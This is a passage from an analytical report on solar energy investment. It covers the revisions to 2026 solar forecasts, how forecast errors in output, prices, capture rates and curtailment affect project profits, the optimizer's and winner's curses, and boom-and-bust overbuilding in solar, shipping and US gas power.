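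That simple extrapolation was close for nearly a decade. The world had about 300 GW of solar at the end of 2016 and just over 3,000 GW at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 29% a year. Another year at that rate would add about 870 GW in 2026, but BNEF now expects only 556 GW. Extrapolation was more accurate than the experts' forecasts until growth slowed, but it could not show when that would happen.

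The IEA's critics may have overestimated growth. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected global solar additions to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and thought 3,000 GW a year was possible in the 2030s. Øvrebø reports much lower forecasts for 2030 of 632 GW from the IEA and 658 GW from BNEF. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer could still be right, but annual additions would have to grow by more than half from their 2025 level within five years.

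Commercial forecasters were already becoming too optimistic before 2026. In early 2025, BNEF projected that installations could reach 700 GW that year, pv magazine reports. BNEF ultimately counted 655 GW, so its projection was 7% too high.

### The forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, BNEF forecast that the world would add 649 GW in 2026, only 6 GW less than in 2025. Its analyst Jenny Chase put the margin of error at 10%, or about 65 GW. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) sets out how the forecast changed during the year:

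| Date of BNEF's forecast for 2026 | China | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 341 GW | 308 GW | 649 GW |
| August 2026 | about 311 GW | about 338 GW | 649 GW |
| October 2026 | 271 GW | 313 GW | 584 GW |
| 30 November 2026 | 243 GW | 313 GW | 556 GW |

If the latest figure is right, the December forecast was 93 GW too high, well outside its margin of error. The entire overestimate came from China, where the forecast was 40% too high. For the rest of the world it was 5 GW too low. The problem wasn't visible in the world total for months, because in August BNEF had lowered its figure for China by about 30 GW and raised its figure for the rest of the world by the same amount.

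China's fall came after the government replaced guaranteed payments for new solar plants with auctions and market prices in June 2025. Chase and colleagues at BNEF also attributed it to saturation in major markets, with more curtailment and lower prices for solar power. They wrote that most solar analysts had seriously underestimated growth for nearly two decades. Forecasters had long expected such obstacles to slow growth. They were right that the obstacles would matter but expected them to take effect much too soon.

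Other forecasters also predicted that additions would fall, but by less than BNEF now expects, which is about 15% worldwide and 37% in China. S&P Global expected a drop of less than 10% worldwide, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*, and a drop of 24% in China. SolarPower Europe forecast an 8% drop worldwide, to 612 GW. Its low scenario was a 25% drop, and its high scenario, in TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*, was a new record of 724 GW. BNEF's worldwide figure lies inside that range, but the range was very wide, and SolarPower Europe made its forecast later, when the total for 2025 was already known.

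BNEF expects solar additions to fall in 2026 for the first time in records that go back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). The data company GlobalData also expects a fall in 2026, but says it would be the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

### How the IEA changed its forecast

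In *Renewables 2025*, its medium-term report published in October 2025, the IEA still expected the world's renewable capacity to more than double by 2030, with solar leading the growth (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*). RTÉ reported that the agency had slightly lowered its outlook from the year before.

A year later, in *Renewables 2026*, the IEA forecast that additions of all renewables would fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that this would end 21 consecutive record years. The IEA expects solar additions to fall by 14%, from 634 to 547 GW.

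The IEA changed its longer-term forecast much less. It cut the renewable capacity it expects China to add between 2026 and 2030 by almost 116 GW, nearly all of it solar, which Joule Post puts at a 5% cut. The 13% in Kizhakedath's title does not fit the IEA's totals, because the agency expects China to add nearly 2,520 GW by 2031. The IEA thus treats 2026 mainly as a setback after which growth resumes from a lower level.

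The IEA has also moved away from treating official policy as a ceiling. China's government aims for at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030, which would require adding about 190 GW a year. The IEA expects China to exceed that target by almost 30%.

### What forecasters now expect for 2030

The new forecasts look rather like the flat lines in Hoekstra's graph. The IEA expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, slightly less than the world added in 2025. BNEF now forecasts over 200 GW less for 2030 than it did in mid-2025, when its outlook was most optimistic.

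The evidence for a plateau is stronger than it was in 2016 or 2018, because curtailment and low midday prices are already slowing construction in large markets. But a forecast made during a slump can give too much weight to the latest bad year. Cheaper batteries or faster growth in daytime demand could make current forecasts too low again, and cuts in support in other markets could make them too high.

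The long run of low forecasts is not a good reason simply to raise new ones. In 2021, the IEA had to raise its forecast by 25% within six months. Adding the same 25% to BNEF's December 2025 forecast would have given 811 GW for 2026, which is 46% more than BNEF now expects. The original forecast was 17% more.

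## How does forecast error decide which projects are built?

Developers decide on one plant at a time, using a forecast of its profit. The forecast has five main parts: the plant's output, the average market price, the capture rate, curtailment and the cost of capital. They combine as

$$\text{yearly surplus} = E(1-c) \times r\bar{P} - (A + K)$$

Here $E$ is the energy the plant could produce in a year, $c$ the share lost to unpaid curtailment, $r$ the capture rate and $\bar{P}$ the average price over all hours. $A$ is the yearly running cost, and $K$ is the yearly payment that repays the building cost with the required return. The surplus is what remains after that return.

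The 100 MW plant from the first section needs 32.7 euros per MWh to cover its costs. Suppose its owners expect an average price of 50 euros, a capture rate of 80% and no curtailment. The capture price is then 40 euros, and the plant earns 6.8 million euros a year against costs of 5.56 million, leaving a surplus of 1.24 million. If prices turn out 10% lower, revenue falls by 0.68 million while costs stay the same, and the surplus shrinks by 55%. Each 1% of lost revenue removes 40/(40 − 32.7), or about 5.5%, of the surplus.

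| What turns out worse than forecast | Surplus lost per year | Share of expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate of 70% instead of 80% | 0.85 million euros | 68% |
| Average price of 45 euros instead of 50 | 0.68 million euros | 55% |
| Required return of 7% instead of 6% | 0.48 million euros | 38% |
| Output 6.3% lower | 0.43 million euros | 35% |
| Unpaid curtailment of 5% instead of none | 0.34 million euros | 27% |

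Small errors in the same direction can erase the surplus. If output is 6% lower than forecast, the average price is 5% lower, the capture rate is 75% and curtailment is 3%, revenue falls by 19% and no longer covers the plant's costs.

### Output: P50 and P90 in practice

Before lending, banks ask engineers for two estimates of a plant's yearly output, called the P50 and the P90. The plant has a 50% chance of exceeding its P50 and a 90% chance of exceeding its P90. If the example plant has a P50 of 170,000 MWh and the estimate has a standard deviation of 5%, its P90 is 1.28 standard deviations lower, at about 159,000 MWh. A cloudy year matters little over the life of a plant, because sunny years make up for it. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) points out that bias over many years is what matters in these estimates.

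US plants show such a bias. In 2020, kWh Analytics, a company that insures solar projects against low output, compared P50 estimates with results for about 30% of US solar capacity. Projects produced 6.3% less than their P50 on average, even after adjusting for weather, according to projectfinance.law's *Overestimation of solar output*. Average output was therefore about as low as the P90 in the example, which should be a rare result. Fregosi (2026), of the US research institute EPRI, estimates the shortfall at 5% to 8%, partly from the same company's data. kWh Analytics benefits when investors worry about low output, but most of the largest US solar owners supplied the data for its 2020 comparison.

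Owners bear such a shortfall before lenders do. Suppose the example plant's loan payments are 4.31 million euros a year, so the 5.6 million expected after running costs covers them 1.3 times. If output is 6.3% lower, income after running costs still covers them 1.2 times. The lender receives every payment, but the amount left for the owners falls by a third.

Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found smaller errors at the start of a plant's life. In *System-level performance and degradation of 21 GWDC of utility-scale PV plants* (2020), they modelled what 411 US plants should have produced, given their design and local sunshine. In its first full year, the median plant produced 0.6% less than the model predicted. Among 77 plants whose power purchase agreements stated an expected output, the median plant exceeded it by 3.4%. Developers tend to state a cautious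 figure in these contracts because it is usually the benchmark for a performance guarantee.

*Plant-level performance and degradation of 31 GWDC of utility-scale PV* (2022) extended the study to 631 plants. In their first year, 61% of the plants produced less than the model predicted, and the median gap was 2.1%. Errors in the model may explain some of the shortfall. Hourly models miss brief peaks in sunshine when the panels produce more than the inverters can handle, which can reduce output by 1% to 4%. Wildfire smoke, which is also hard to model, reportedly cut solar output in the western United States by as much as 6% in 2020.

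Investors fared worse after the first year, when output fell by 1.2% a year, while most PPAs assumed 0.5%. The 1.2% includes losses from broken inverters and other faults that owners can repair, and Bolinger and colleagues found a decline of only 0.7% a year among newer, larger plants with more panels per inverter. A yearly decline of 1.2% instead of 0.5% would raise the price the example plant needs from 34.4 to 36.9 euros per MWh.

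The laboratory's results and those of kWh Analytics are more similar than they appear. S&P Global reported that kWh Analytics lowered each plant's P50 every year by the decline the owner had assumed. A plant that starts 2.1% below its P50 and then declines 0.7 percentage points a year faster than assumed will be about 5% below the adjusted P50 in its fifth year.

Optimistic assumptions can persist because the people who make them often don't see the results. In PV Tech's *Missing production forecasts may damage US solar industry’s reputation with investors*, an industry veteran named Kaminsky says that forecasters have used the same 0.5% decline for 15 years despite contrary evidence. Developers typically sell a project or hand it over to an asset manager, so they are slow to learn how it performs.

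### The price level

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) regularly compares its old projections with what happened. Its gas price projections matter for solar because gas plants often set the electricity price. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) found that gas prices had generally been lower than projected, mainly because shale gas became cheap to produce. In some years, gas production exceeded even the agency's scenario for abundant supply.

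The direction of the error has varied, which makes the error hard to correct. In EIA's older *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, gas price projections in one group of Outlooks missed by an average of 63.5% and were too high 61% of the time. Projections in another group missed by an average of 28.9% and were too high only 23% of the time.

Electricity prices were close to EIA's projections or slightly below them. This was partly luck, since cheap gas and cheaper renewables offset the higher investment and compliance costs that EIA had expected. The result offers solar owners limited reassurance, because EIA's average price is what customers pay, including the cost of the grid, and wholesale prices vary much more. Even customer prices can be hard to predict a year ahead. EIA's projection of the average US household price in 2026 rose by 12% between its 2025 and 2026 Outlooks, according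 to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*.

### Capture rate, curtailment and interest

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for solar capture rates. Consultancies sell most long-range capture price forecasts privately, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A rough substitute is the error from assuming that capture rates stay the same. Germany's capture rate was 77% in 2023 and 53% in 2025, so an investor who assumed no change would have overestimated the 2025 rate by 45%.

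There is also little public evidence on curtailment forecasts, but the Berkeley studies show how quickly losses from curtailment can grow. In data up to 2018, curtailment added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly decline in US plants' output. The second study, published two years later with two more years of data, put the figure at 0.4 points. An investor who relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated the losses.

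The cost of capital is uncertain for a shorter time, because owners can often fix the interest rate on a loan around the start of construction. Before the rate is fixed, a developer who has already agreed a selling price can lose much of the surplus if rates rise, as the table shows. Owners who need to refinance later face the same risk.

When other developers build more solar than expected, the average price and the capture rate both fall and curtailment rises. A developer who misjudges how much rivals will build will therefore get several parts of the forecast wrong at once, and these errors are less likely to cancel out than independent ones.

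### Why unbiased forecasts still disappoint

Investors who choose the project with the highest estimated value can expect it to be worth less than they estimated, on average, even if their estimates across all projects are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value has been overestimated.

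Suppose developers are considering 1,000 solar projects, each of which would truly break even. Their forecasts of profit have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of cost, so the average forecast is zero, which is correct. Developers build only the projects with a forecast profit above 10%. That requires an error of more than one standard deviation, so about 16% of the projects, or 159, go ahead. The average forecast among them is

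$$10\% \times \frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 10\% \times \frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 15\%$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the probability below a given point. Investors expect a profit of 15% and get nothing. Developers with forecasts that are too low don't build, so no pessimistic projects exist to balance the optimistic ones. When some projects are truly profitable, forecasts that are too low also stop good plants, but those mistakes never appear in performance data.

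The more options a developer compares, the more it is likely to overestimate the one it chooses. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected overestimate for equally good options at about 0.85 standard deviations of forecast error when choosing the best of three, and about two when choosing the best of 30. If the standard deviation is 10% of a site's cost, a developer choosing among 30 equally good sites would expect to overestimate the winner's value by about 20% of its cost.

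This could also explain part of the P50 shortfall. If engineers' output estimates were unbiased with a standard deviation of 5%, choosing the highest of six independent estimates would lead to an average shortfall of about 6.3%. This calculation is hypothetical, and repeated errors such as the 0.5% decline clearly also contribute, but a shortfall in completed plants doesn't by itself prove that the engineers were biased.

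Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this after correcting an error in their original simulation. When one site is much better than the rest, it is likely to have the highest estimate because it is the best, and luck matters less.

### How to correct a forecast for selection

The remedy is to move each forecast towards the average for similar projects, by an amount that depends on how unreliable the forecast is. Suppose the true profits of candidate projects have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a project's true profit, given a forecast $f$, is

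$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(f-m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example above, all projects truly break even, so $m$ and $\tau$ are zero and the corrected forecast is zero for every project. If true profits instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, the fraction is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, and a forecast of 15% becomes 3%.

Shrinkage can also change which projects a developer should build. If the average candidate loses 5%, the same 15% forecast shrinks to −5 + 0.2 × 20 = −1%, so the developer should reject the project. The forecast would have to exceed 20% to justify building.

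Shrinkage matters most when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose again that the average candidate breaks even. One project has a forecast profit of 12% and is in a familiar market, where forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5%. Another has a forecast profit of 18% and is in a new market, where the standard deviation is 10%. After shrinkage, the expected profit is 6% for the first project and 3.6% for the second. An investor who ranks projects by their original forecasts will choose the second, and so put money into the market where forecasts are less reliable.

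The difficulty is choosing $m$ and $\tau$. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a wrong assumption about the average leaves some of the bias in place. A developer who takes the average from other projects' sales brochures would correct very little of the bias. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the method reduced selection bias in evaluations at Meta. However, companies like Meta can run many experiments and soon learn the results, whereas solar investors may wait decades to learn a plant's true profit.

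### Auctions and the winner's curse

Many governments select projects by auction, offering long-term contracts to the developers that bid the lowest price per MWh. If all bidders face the same true cost, the lowest bid tends to come from whoever underestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it for oil leases in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), which Smith and Winkler cite.

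Suppose every bidder needs 32.7 euros per MWh, estimates that figure with a standard deviation of 10%, and bids its own estimate. The winning bid then averages 30.9 euros with two bidders, 28.9 with five, and 27.7 with ten. More bidders therefore lead to a lower price and a larger loss for the winner, who may then abandon the project.

Experienced bidders can protect themselves by raising their bids, and raising them more when they face more rivals. In the five-bidder case, the winner would break even on average if everyone added 13% to their estimate. Real bidders also differ in their costs, so a low bid may come from a developer with cheap land or a good grid connection. The size of the curse in real solar auctions depends on how well bidders already allow for it.

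### Underestimating how much rivals will build

Developers can also share the same error, which comparing their forecasts will not reveal. In the midday price curve from the section on cannibalisation, the price is 80 euros minus 4 euros for each gigawatt of solar output. A developer who expects 10 GW forecasts a price of 40 euros, but if rivals bring the total to 14 GW, the price is 24 euros. If that were the example plant's average capture price, its owners would lose 8.7 euros per MWh instead of gaining 7.3, and their return would be about 2.5%, below the required 6%.

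The effect could also be large outside this simple example. If the slope that Stiewe and colleagues measured holds, five percentage points more solar than expected, both at home and in neighbouring countries, would lower the example plant's capture price from 40 to about 31 euros, below its cost.

Solar growth forecasts were too low for about two decades, so a developer who relied on them would probably have overestimated capture prices. This is an inference, and testing it would require old capture price forecasts and the amount of solar each one assumed.

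### How much does ignoring cannibalisation inflate a valuation?

Reichenberg, Ekholm and Boomsma (2023), in *Revenue and risk of variable renewable electricity investment*, built a model to measure this error. In their review of earlier investment studies, they found only one in which the electricity price fell as renewable capacity grew. Their model starts with a straight-line price curve:

$$P = m(d - wG)$$

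Here $d$ is demand, $w$ is the total wind and solar capacity, and $G$ is the fraction of that capacity producing at a given moment. The slope $m$ is the amount by which the price rises for each extra gigawatt from other plants. The expected hourly revenue of one megawatt of new capacity is then

$$m d \mu_I - m w \mu_I \mu_G - m w \rho\, \sigma_I \sigma_G$$

where $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ are the mean and standard deviation of the new plant's output, $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are those of all wind and solar output, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The first term is revenue if wind and solar had no effect on prices. The second subtracts the fall in the average price, and the third subtracts the extra loss from producing when other wind and solar plants do.

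Reichenberg and colleagues applied the model to a wind farm in Poland that needs 38 euros per MWh, assuming that wind and solar capacity had grown to equal average demand. An investor who ignores both the fall in the average price and cannibalisation expects 55 euros per MWh, a profit of 17. One who allows only for the lower average price expects 39, enough to break even. With cannibalisation included, the plant earns 31 euros and loses 7 on every MWh. The second investor makes an easy mistake, forecasting the average price correctly but assuming that the plant will receive it.

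The formula also suggests why this matters more for solar. In a system whose only renewable source is wind, or only solar, it simplifies to

$$\text{capture price} = md\left[1 - s\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)\right]$$

where $s$ is the share of demand that the technology supplies. In the Polish weather data, wind output averages 31% of capacity and solar output 15%, and both have a standard deviation of 22%. Each percentage point of market share therefore removes about 1.5% of the starting price for wind and 3.2% for solar. The model holds demand constant, which makes solar look somewhat worse than it is, since people use more electricity by day.

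Reichenberg and colleagues let wind and solar capacity grow at an uncertain rate over the wind farm's life, starting from Poland's 6.4 GW in 2018. They also let the slope of the price curve change with fuel costs, carbon prices and the mix of other plants. Building the wind farm and running it for 25 years costs about 1,800 euros per kilowatt in present value, at a 5% discount rate.

| Assumption about wind and solar | Expected lifetime revenue per kilowatt | Profit as a share of cost |
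|---|---|---|
| No effect on prices | 2,400 euros | 33% |
| Lower prices, capacity stays at 6.4 GW | 2,000 euros | 13% |
| Lower prices, capacity grows 5% a year | 1,700 euros | −3% |
| Lower prices, capacity grows 10% a year | 1,100 euros | −40% |

The 5% row is calculated from the paper's formula, using its default growth rate. The same plant can look like a good, poor or disastrous investment, depending on how much the investor thinks others will build.

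The −40% figure is the least reliable. At 10% growth, average wind and solar output would exceed demand by the end of the plant's life, and the straight-line formula would then give negative prices, which owners could partly avoid by switching off. Reichenberg and colleagues tested this and found a relatively minor effect. They also left out storage and trade with other countries, both of which would keep prices higher.

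Changes in the slope of the price curve affected expected revenue even more than the growth of wind and solar did. Investors therefore need good forecasts of fuel and carbon prices as well as rivals' plans.

Construction cannot be undone, so the chance to wait and learn more also has value. Reichenberg and colleagues calculated how steep the price curve should be before an investor builds. Allowing for the effect of wind and solar on prices raised this threshold by 13% to 67%, and greater uncertainty about future capacity or prices raised it further. A rule of building whenever expected revenue exceeds cost led to immediate investment in many more cases.

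## Why do many investors overbuild at the same time?

Developers can lose a lot of money by underestimating how much their rivals will build, yet many make this mistake in the same years. A classic explanation is the cobweb model, in which producers assume that today's price will still hold when their product reaches the market. When pig prices are high, farmers breed more pigs. The pigs all reach the market together and the price collapses, so farmers breed fewer and the price rises again.

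### Building on today's price

The midday price curve from the section on cannibalisation can be used for a solar example. The price starts at 80 euros per MWh and falls by 4 euros for each gigawatt of solar output. Suppose 8 GW are running, so the price is 48 euros, and new plants need 32.7 euros. Developers start building 2 GW a year as long as the current price is above 32.7 euros, and each plant takes three years to come online.

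| Year | Solar running | Midday price | New plants started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GW | 48 euros | 2 GW |
| 2 | 8 GW | 48 euros | 2 GW |
| 3 | 8 GW | 48 euros | 2 GW |
| 4 | 10 GW | 40 euros | 2 GW |
| 5 | 12 GW | 32 euros | none |
| 6 | 14 GW | 24 euros | none |
| 7 | 16 GW | 16 euros | none |

By the end of year 3, developers have 6 GW under way, enough to bring the price down to 24 euros, though the price has not moved yet. In year 4 the first new plants begin to sell, but 40 euros still looks profitable. Developers who watch only the current price therefore start another 2 GW, and the price eventually falls to 16 euros. If it stayed there, the example plant from the first section would not even earn back its building cost in 30 years.

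Developers would have stopped much earlier if they had counted the plants under construction, and they needed only a list of those plants to do it. The price reaches 32.7 euros at about 11.8 GW, which left room for just under 4 GW of new plants. Developers had started that much by the end of year 2.

The construction delay causes most of the overbuilding. If plants took one year to build instead of three, the same short-sighted developers would see 40 euros in year 2 and 32 in year 3, and would stop at 12 GW.

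A solar glut also lasts longer than a surplus of pigs. Farmers sell the extra pigs within months, and breeding fewer soon raises the price. When solar developers stop building, they only keep the glut from growing, because existing plants can keep running for 30 years. The price then recovers only as demand grows. If midday demand starts at 25 GW and grows by 1% a year, the price rises by about 1 euro a year. It would take about eight years to climb from 24 euros back to 32.7, and more than 15 years from 16.

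### Do people really ignore the pipeline?

Economists object that if gluts were as predictable as the cobweb model implies, some investors would profit by building during the slump and holding back during the boom, which would smooth out the cycle. Ford, and Bunn and Larsen, simulated deregulated electricity markets and found pronounced construction cycles, but only after assuming that investors are short-sighted. Their simulations show that short-sighted investment is enough to cause a cycle, but not that real investors behave that way.

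Arango and Moxnes, in *Cyclical Behaviour in Electricity Markets*, tested this with students at a Norwegian university in 2004. They set up six markets, each with five producers who decided every year how much capacity to add. New capacity took four years to arrive and lasted 16 years. The price was 6 dollars minus 10 cents for each unit of total output, and each unit cost 1 dollar to produce, including the plant. The students knew the rules, played for 70 simulated years and earned real money according to their profits.

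Prices averaged 1.12 dollars, close to the 1.00 that perfect competition would produce, but they swung between zero and several times the cost, in cycles of roughly 10 or 20 years. Experience helped little, and the typical swing was nearly as large in the last 35 years as in the first 35. The cycles were weaker or absent in earlier experiments with shorter delays, which fits the role of lead time in the solar example.

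Demand and costs never changed in these markets, and nobody borrowed money or competed for sites, so the waves came from the players' own decisions. Arango and Moxnes found that investment usually rose with the price the players expected. Players who took account of capacity on order would also have built less when there was a lot of it, but total investment did not show this pattern in any of the six markets. In a simulation of a simple investment rule, giving less weight to capacity on order made the swings larger.

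The pure cobweb rule describes the students less well. They also had to forecast the price four years ahead, and their forecasts followed recent prices only loosely. The investment rule explained, on average, only about 28% of the variation in each market's investment. The students could also earn at most 20 dollars, and they might have been more careful with 60 million euros.

### Cargo ships

Shipowners do risk that kind of money. Dry bulk ships, which carry goods such as iron ore, coal and grain, take one to four years to build and last about 25. The largest company owns only about 3% of the fleet, so each owner faces many rivals whose orders it doesn't control. Ships also have an active second-hand market, so researchers can calculate what an owner earned by buying at a given time, which is much harder to do for solar farms.

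Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, used shipping data from 1976 to 2010. When ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and returns over the following years were low. The new ships brought earnings back down, but buyers had paid as if high earnings would last much longer.

They explain this with two errors. The first is extrapolation, in which owners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it will. If 60% of a surge survives each year but owners believe that 80% does, they expect about half of it to remain after three years, when only about a fifth will. The second is competition neglect, which means failing to allow for rivals who respond to the same high prices by building too. A solar developer who expects a spike in gas prices to last is extrapolating. Even a developer who forecasts gas prices correctly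 neglects competition by assuming that nobody else will build in response to them.

Greenwood and Hanson's 2013 *Internet Appendix* sets out the mathematics. If the industry will really add $I$ ships, each owner expects it to add only $\theta I$, where $\theta$ is 1 for owners who fully allow for rivals and 0 for owners who ignore them. When demand rises permanently, the industry each year closes a fraction $-z$ of the gap between the current fleet and the fleet that demand can support, where

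$$z = \frac{(kr + \theta B) - \sqrt{(kr+\theta B)^2 + 4k\theta B}}{2k\theta}$$

Here $r$ is the return owners require, $B$ is how much each extra ship lowers everyone's earnings, and $k$ measures how quickly costs rise when the industry expands faster. If $\theta$ is zero, $z$ is $-B/(kr)$.

Suppose $r$ is 6%, $B$ is a tenth of $k$, and demand now supports 100 more ships. Owners who fully allow for rivals add 25 in the first year and approach 100 gradually. If they expect only half of their rivals' response, they add 35. That is not yet a glut, but they overpay for the ships because they expect high earnings to last longer than they will. If they ignore rivals, they add 167 in the first year and then have to shrink the fleet. In this model, an industry that fully allows for rivals never overshoots a permanent rise in demand.

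Extrapolation makes owners respond too strongly to demand in the first place, but does not change $z$. Each error worsens the damage from the other. When Greenwood and Hanson estimated the model, they needed both errors to reproduce the data, and found that modest errors were enough to cause large swings in prices and investment.

Doshchyn challenged this account in *Sinking Ships* (2023), which extended the data to 2020 and separated global recessions from other times. In recessions, low ship prices and earnings were followed by high returns. A one-standard-deviation fall in ship prices predicted returns about 12 percentage points higher over the next year and 25 points over two years. Outside recessions, Doshchyn found no reliable link, whereas purchases made in good times should have led to predictably poor returns if owners regularly overreacted in booms.

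Doshchyn's explanation is a shortage of cash. In a recession, owners in trouble have to sell ships, but the natural buyers, other shipping companies, are short of money too. Prices therefore fall below what the ships are worth, and buyers who still have cash get a bargain. Forced auctions of ships do rise sharply in recessions. Doshchyn also found a weaker link over the whole period than Greenwood and Hanson had reported, and attributes the difference to ten more years of data, a stricter statistical method and a correction for changes in the size of the ships behind the price series.

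The challenge is strong for ship prices and earnings but weaker for investment, which matters most for overbuilding. Doshchyn's investment data start only in 1996. Over that whole period, an investment rate one standard deviation higher (about 10% of the fleet) still predicted returns about seven percentage points lower over the next two years. The data cannot rule out that investment predicts one- and two-year returns equally well in booms and recessions. The shipping data therefore provide some evidence that heavy building leads to poor returns, but the claim that shipowners misjudge their rivals is less secure than it was in 2015.

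### Cycles in power markets

Real electricity markets have a much shorter record. Britain and Norway had shown no significant cycles after about a decade of deregulation, according to Arango and Moxnes. In *Cycles in deregulated electricity markets*, Arango and Larsen (2011) examined two decades of data from the oldest deregulated markets. They found support for cycles in England and Chile, and ambiguous evidence in the Nordic market, which might have been halfway through its first cycle. If a full cycle lasts 10 or 20 years, two decades contain only one or two, too few to distinguish a regular pattern from chance.

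The United States offers a better test because only some states changed their rules. Starting in the mid-1990s, 22 states and the District of Columbia restructured their electricity markets to let independent companies build power plants and compete with the old regional monopolies. Hill (2016) compared these states with the rest in *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets*. Between 1999 and 2006, companies spent over $240 billion to add more than 250 GW of gas-fired capacity nationwide. The figures below cover combined-cycle plants, which efficiently use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine.

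| Combined-cycle gas capacity added | Restructured states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 8 GW | 6 GW |
| 2000–2006 | 129 GW | 61 GW |
| 2007–2013 | 17 GW | 26 GW |

Other states had a boom too, so deregulation cannot be the whole explanation. Better turbines, cheap gas and growing demand affected the whole country. *Excessive entry and investment in deregulated markets* (2021), the published version of the study, uses synthetic control to isolate the effect of restructuring. This method compares the restructured states with weighted mixtures of other states, chosen to resemble them before the change. Seven years after restructuring, capacity in the restructured states was 17% higher than in the mixtures.

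Hill also found unusually large reserves in the restructured states and a string of bankruptcies among plant owners. These point to private overbuilding, whereas higher capacity than in the regulated states could, by itself, mean only that the regulated states built too little. The 2021 article estimates a net loss to society of $18.85 billion, even after counting an environmental gain of $27.6 billion, so the extra capacity would be system overbuilding as well.

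Official forecasts gave developers little idea of how much their rivals were building. In 1996 the EIA projected 45 GW of combined-cycle capacity for 2010. It raised that projection to 93 GW in its 2000 edition and to 140 GW in 2002, when the boom was well under way. Actual capacity in 2010 was 239 GW. Solar developers had a similar problem during the two decades when growth forecasts were too low.

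Yet in September 2000, *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment* (Seiple and Leitner, 2000) warned that much of the country was about to have a glut of power plants. Seiple and Leitner were consultants who had counted the plants in operation, under construction or in advanced development. They expected about 75 GW of new capacity in 2000 and 2001, roughly as much as in the whole of the 1990s. In Texas and the northeast, they predicted at least 20% more capacity than the market needed, nearly all of it already under construction. Gas plants take two to three years to build, so if a gas plant opened after 2003, its developers started building it after this warning was published.

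### Could sensible investors overbuild too?

This doesn't prove that competition neglect caused the gas boom. Hill favours three other causes: a lack of coordination, contagion and cheap credit. Contagion is almost the opposite of ignoring rivals, because developers see more companies entering than they expected, conclude that those companies know something and follow them. Under contagion, a longer pipeline encourages building, so publishing it could make the boom worse.

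Cheap credit can make extra building reasonable. If the example solar plant's backers required a 3% return instead of 6%, the plant would need only 25.1 euros per MWh, and the midday price curve would have room for 13.7 GW instead of 11.8. At a price of 25 euros, owners who have fixed their financing at 3% lose nothing, but older plants with more expensive loans lose money. Seiple and Leitner considered easy capital at the top of the market the main cause of boom and bust in most commodity industries. Easy capital alone cannot explain why restructured states built so much more than the others, because interest rates fell for everyone. It may have had a greater effect in those states, though, because independent developers were free to use the money.

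Developers may also knowingly build too early because they fear losing a good site or grid connection. These can remain valuable for decades, but the right to use them may lapse if the developer waits, so accepting a few years of low prices may cost less than giving them up. Subsidy deadlines create a similar rush. Such rushes can produce the same glut as a forecasting error, but better forecasts would not prevent them.

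Even developers with perfect knowledge of the market can overbuild if they have to decide at the same moment. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 GW project, 8 GW are already running, and the market has room for about 4 GW more. If all ten build, they all lose money, and if nobody builds, they all miss a profit. Without a way to agree on who goes first, a rational developer might in effect leave the decision to chance. Building becomes a break-even bet when each of the others builds with a probability of 31%, because the expected price is then

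$$80 - 4 \times (8 + 1 + 9 \times 0.314) \approx 32.7$$

About 39% of the time, four or more developers will build, which pushes the price below 32.7 euros. At other times too few will build. Developers in this example are right on average, so they would not be disappointed repeatedly. The problem would largely disappear if they decided in turn and could see each other's commitments.

Finally, investors can be unlucky. If midday demand turns out 1 GW lower than everyone reasonably expected, the price falls by 4 euros for every plant. In the United States, weak growth in electricity sales kept reserves high after the gas boom, and the 2008 recession prolonged the surplus. A single bust is therefore weak evidence that the original decisions were foolish.

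Developers' own forecasts from when they decided to build would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. If they assumed 2 GW of new plants when public records listed 6 GW, they neglected competition. If they counted all 6 GW and built anyway, they were probably racing the others or expecting some of them to drop out. If they counted correctly and demand then fell short, they were unlucky. Lenders and consultants hold many such forecasts but rarely publish them.

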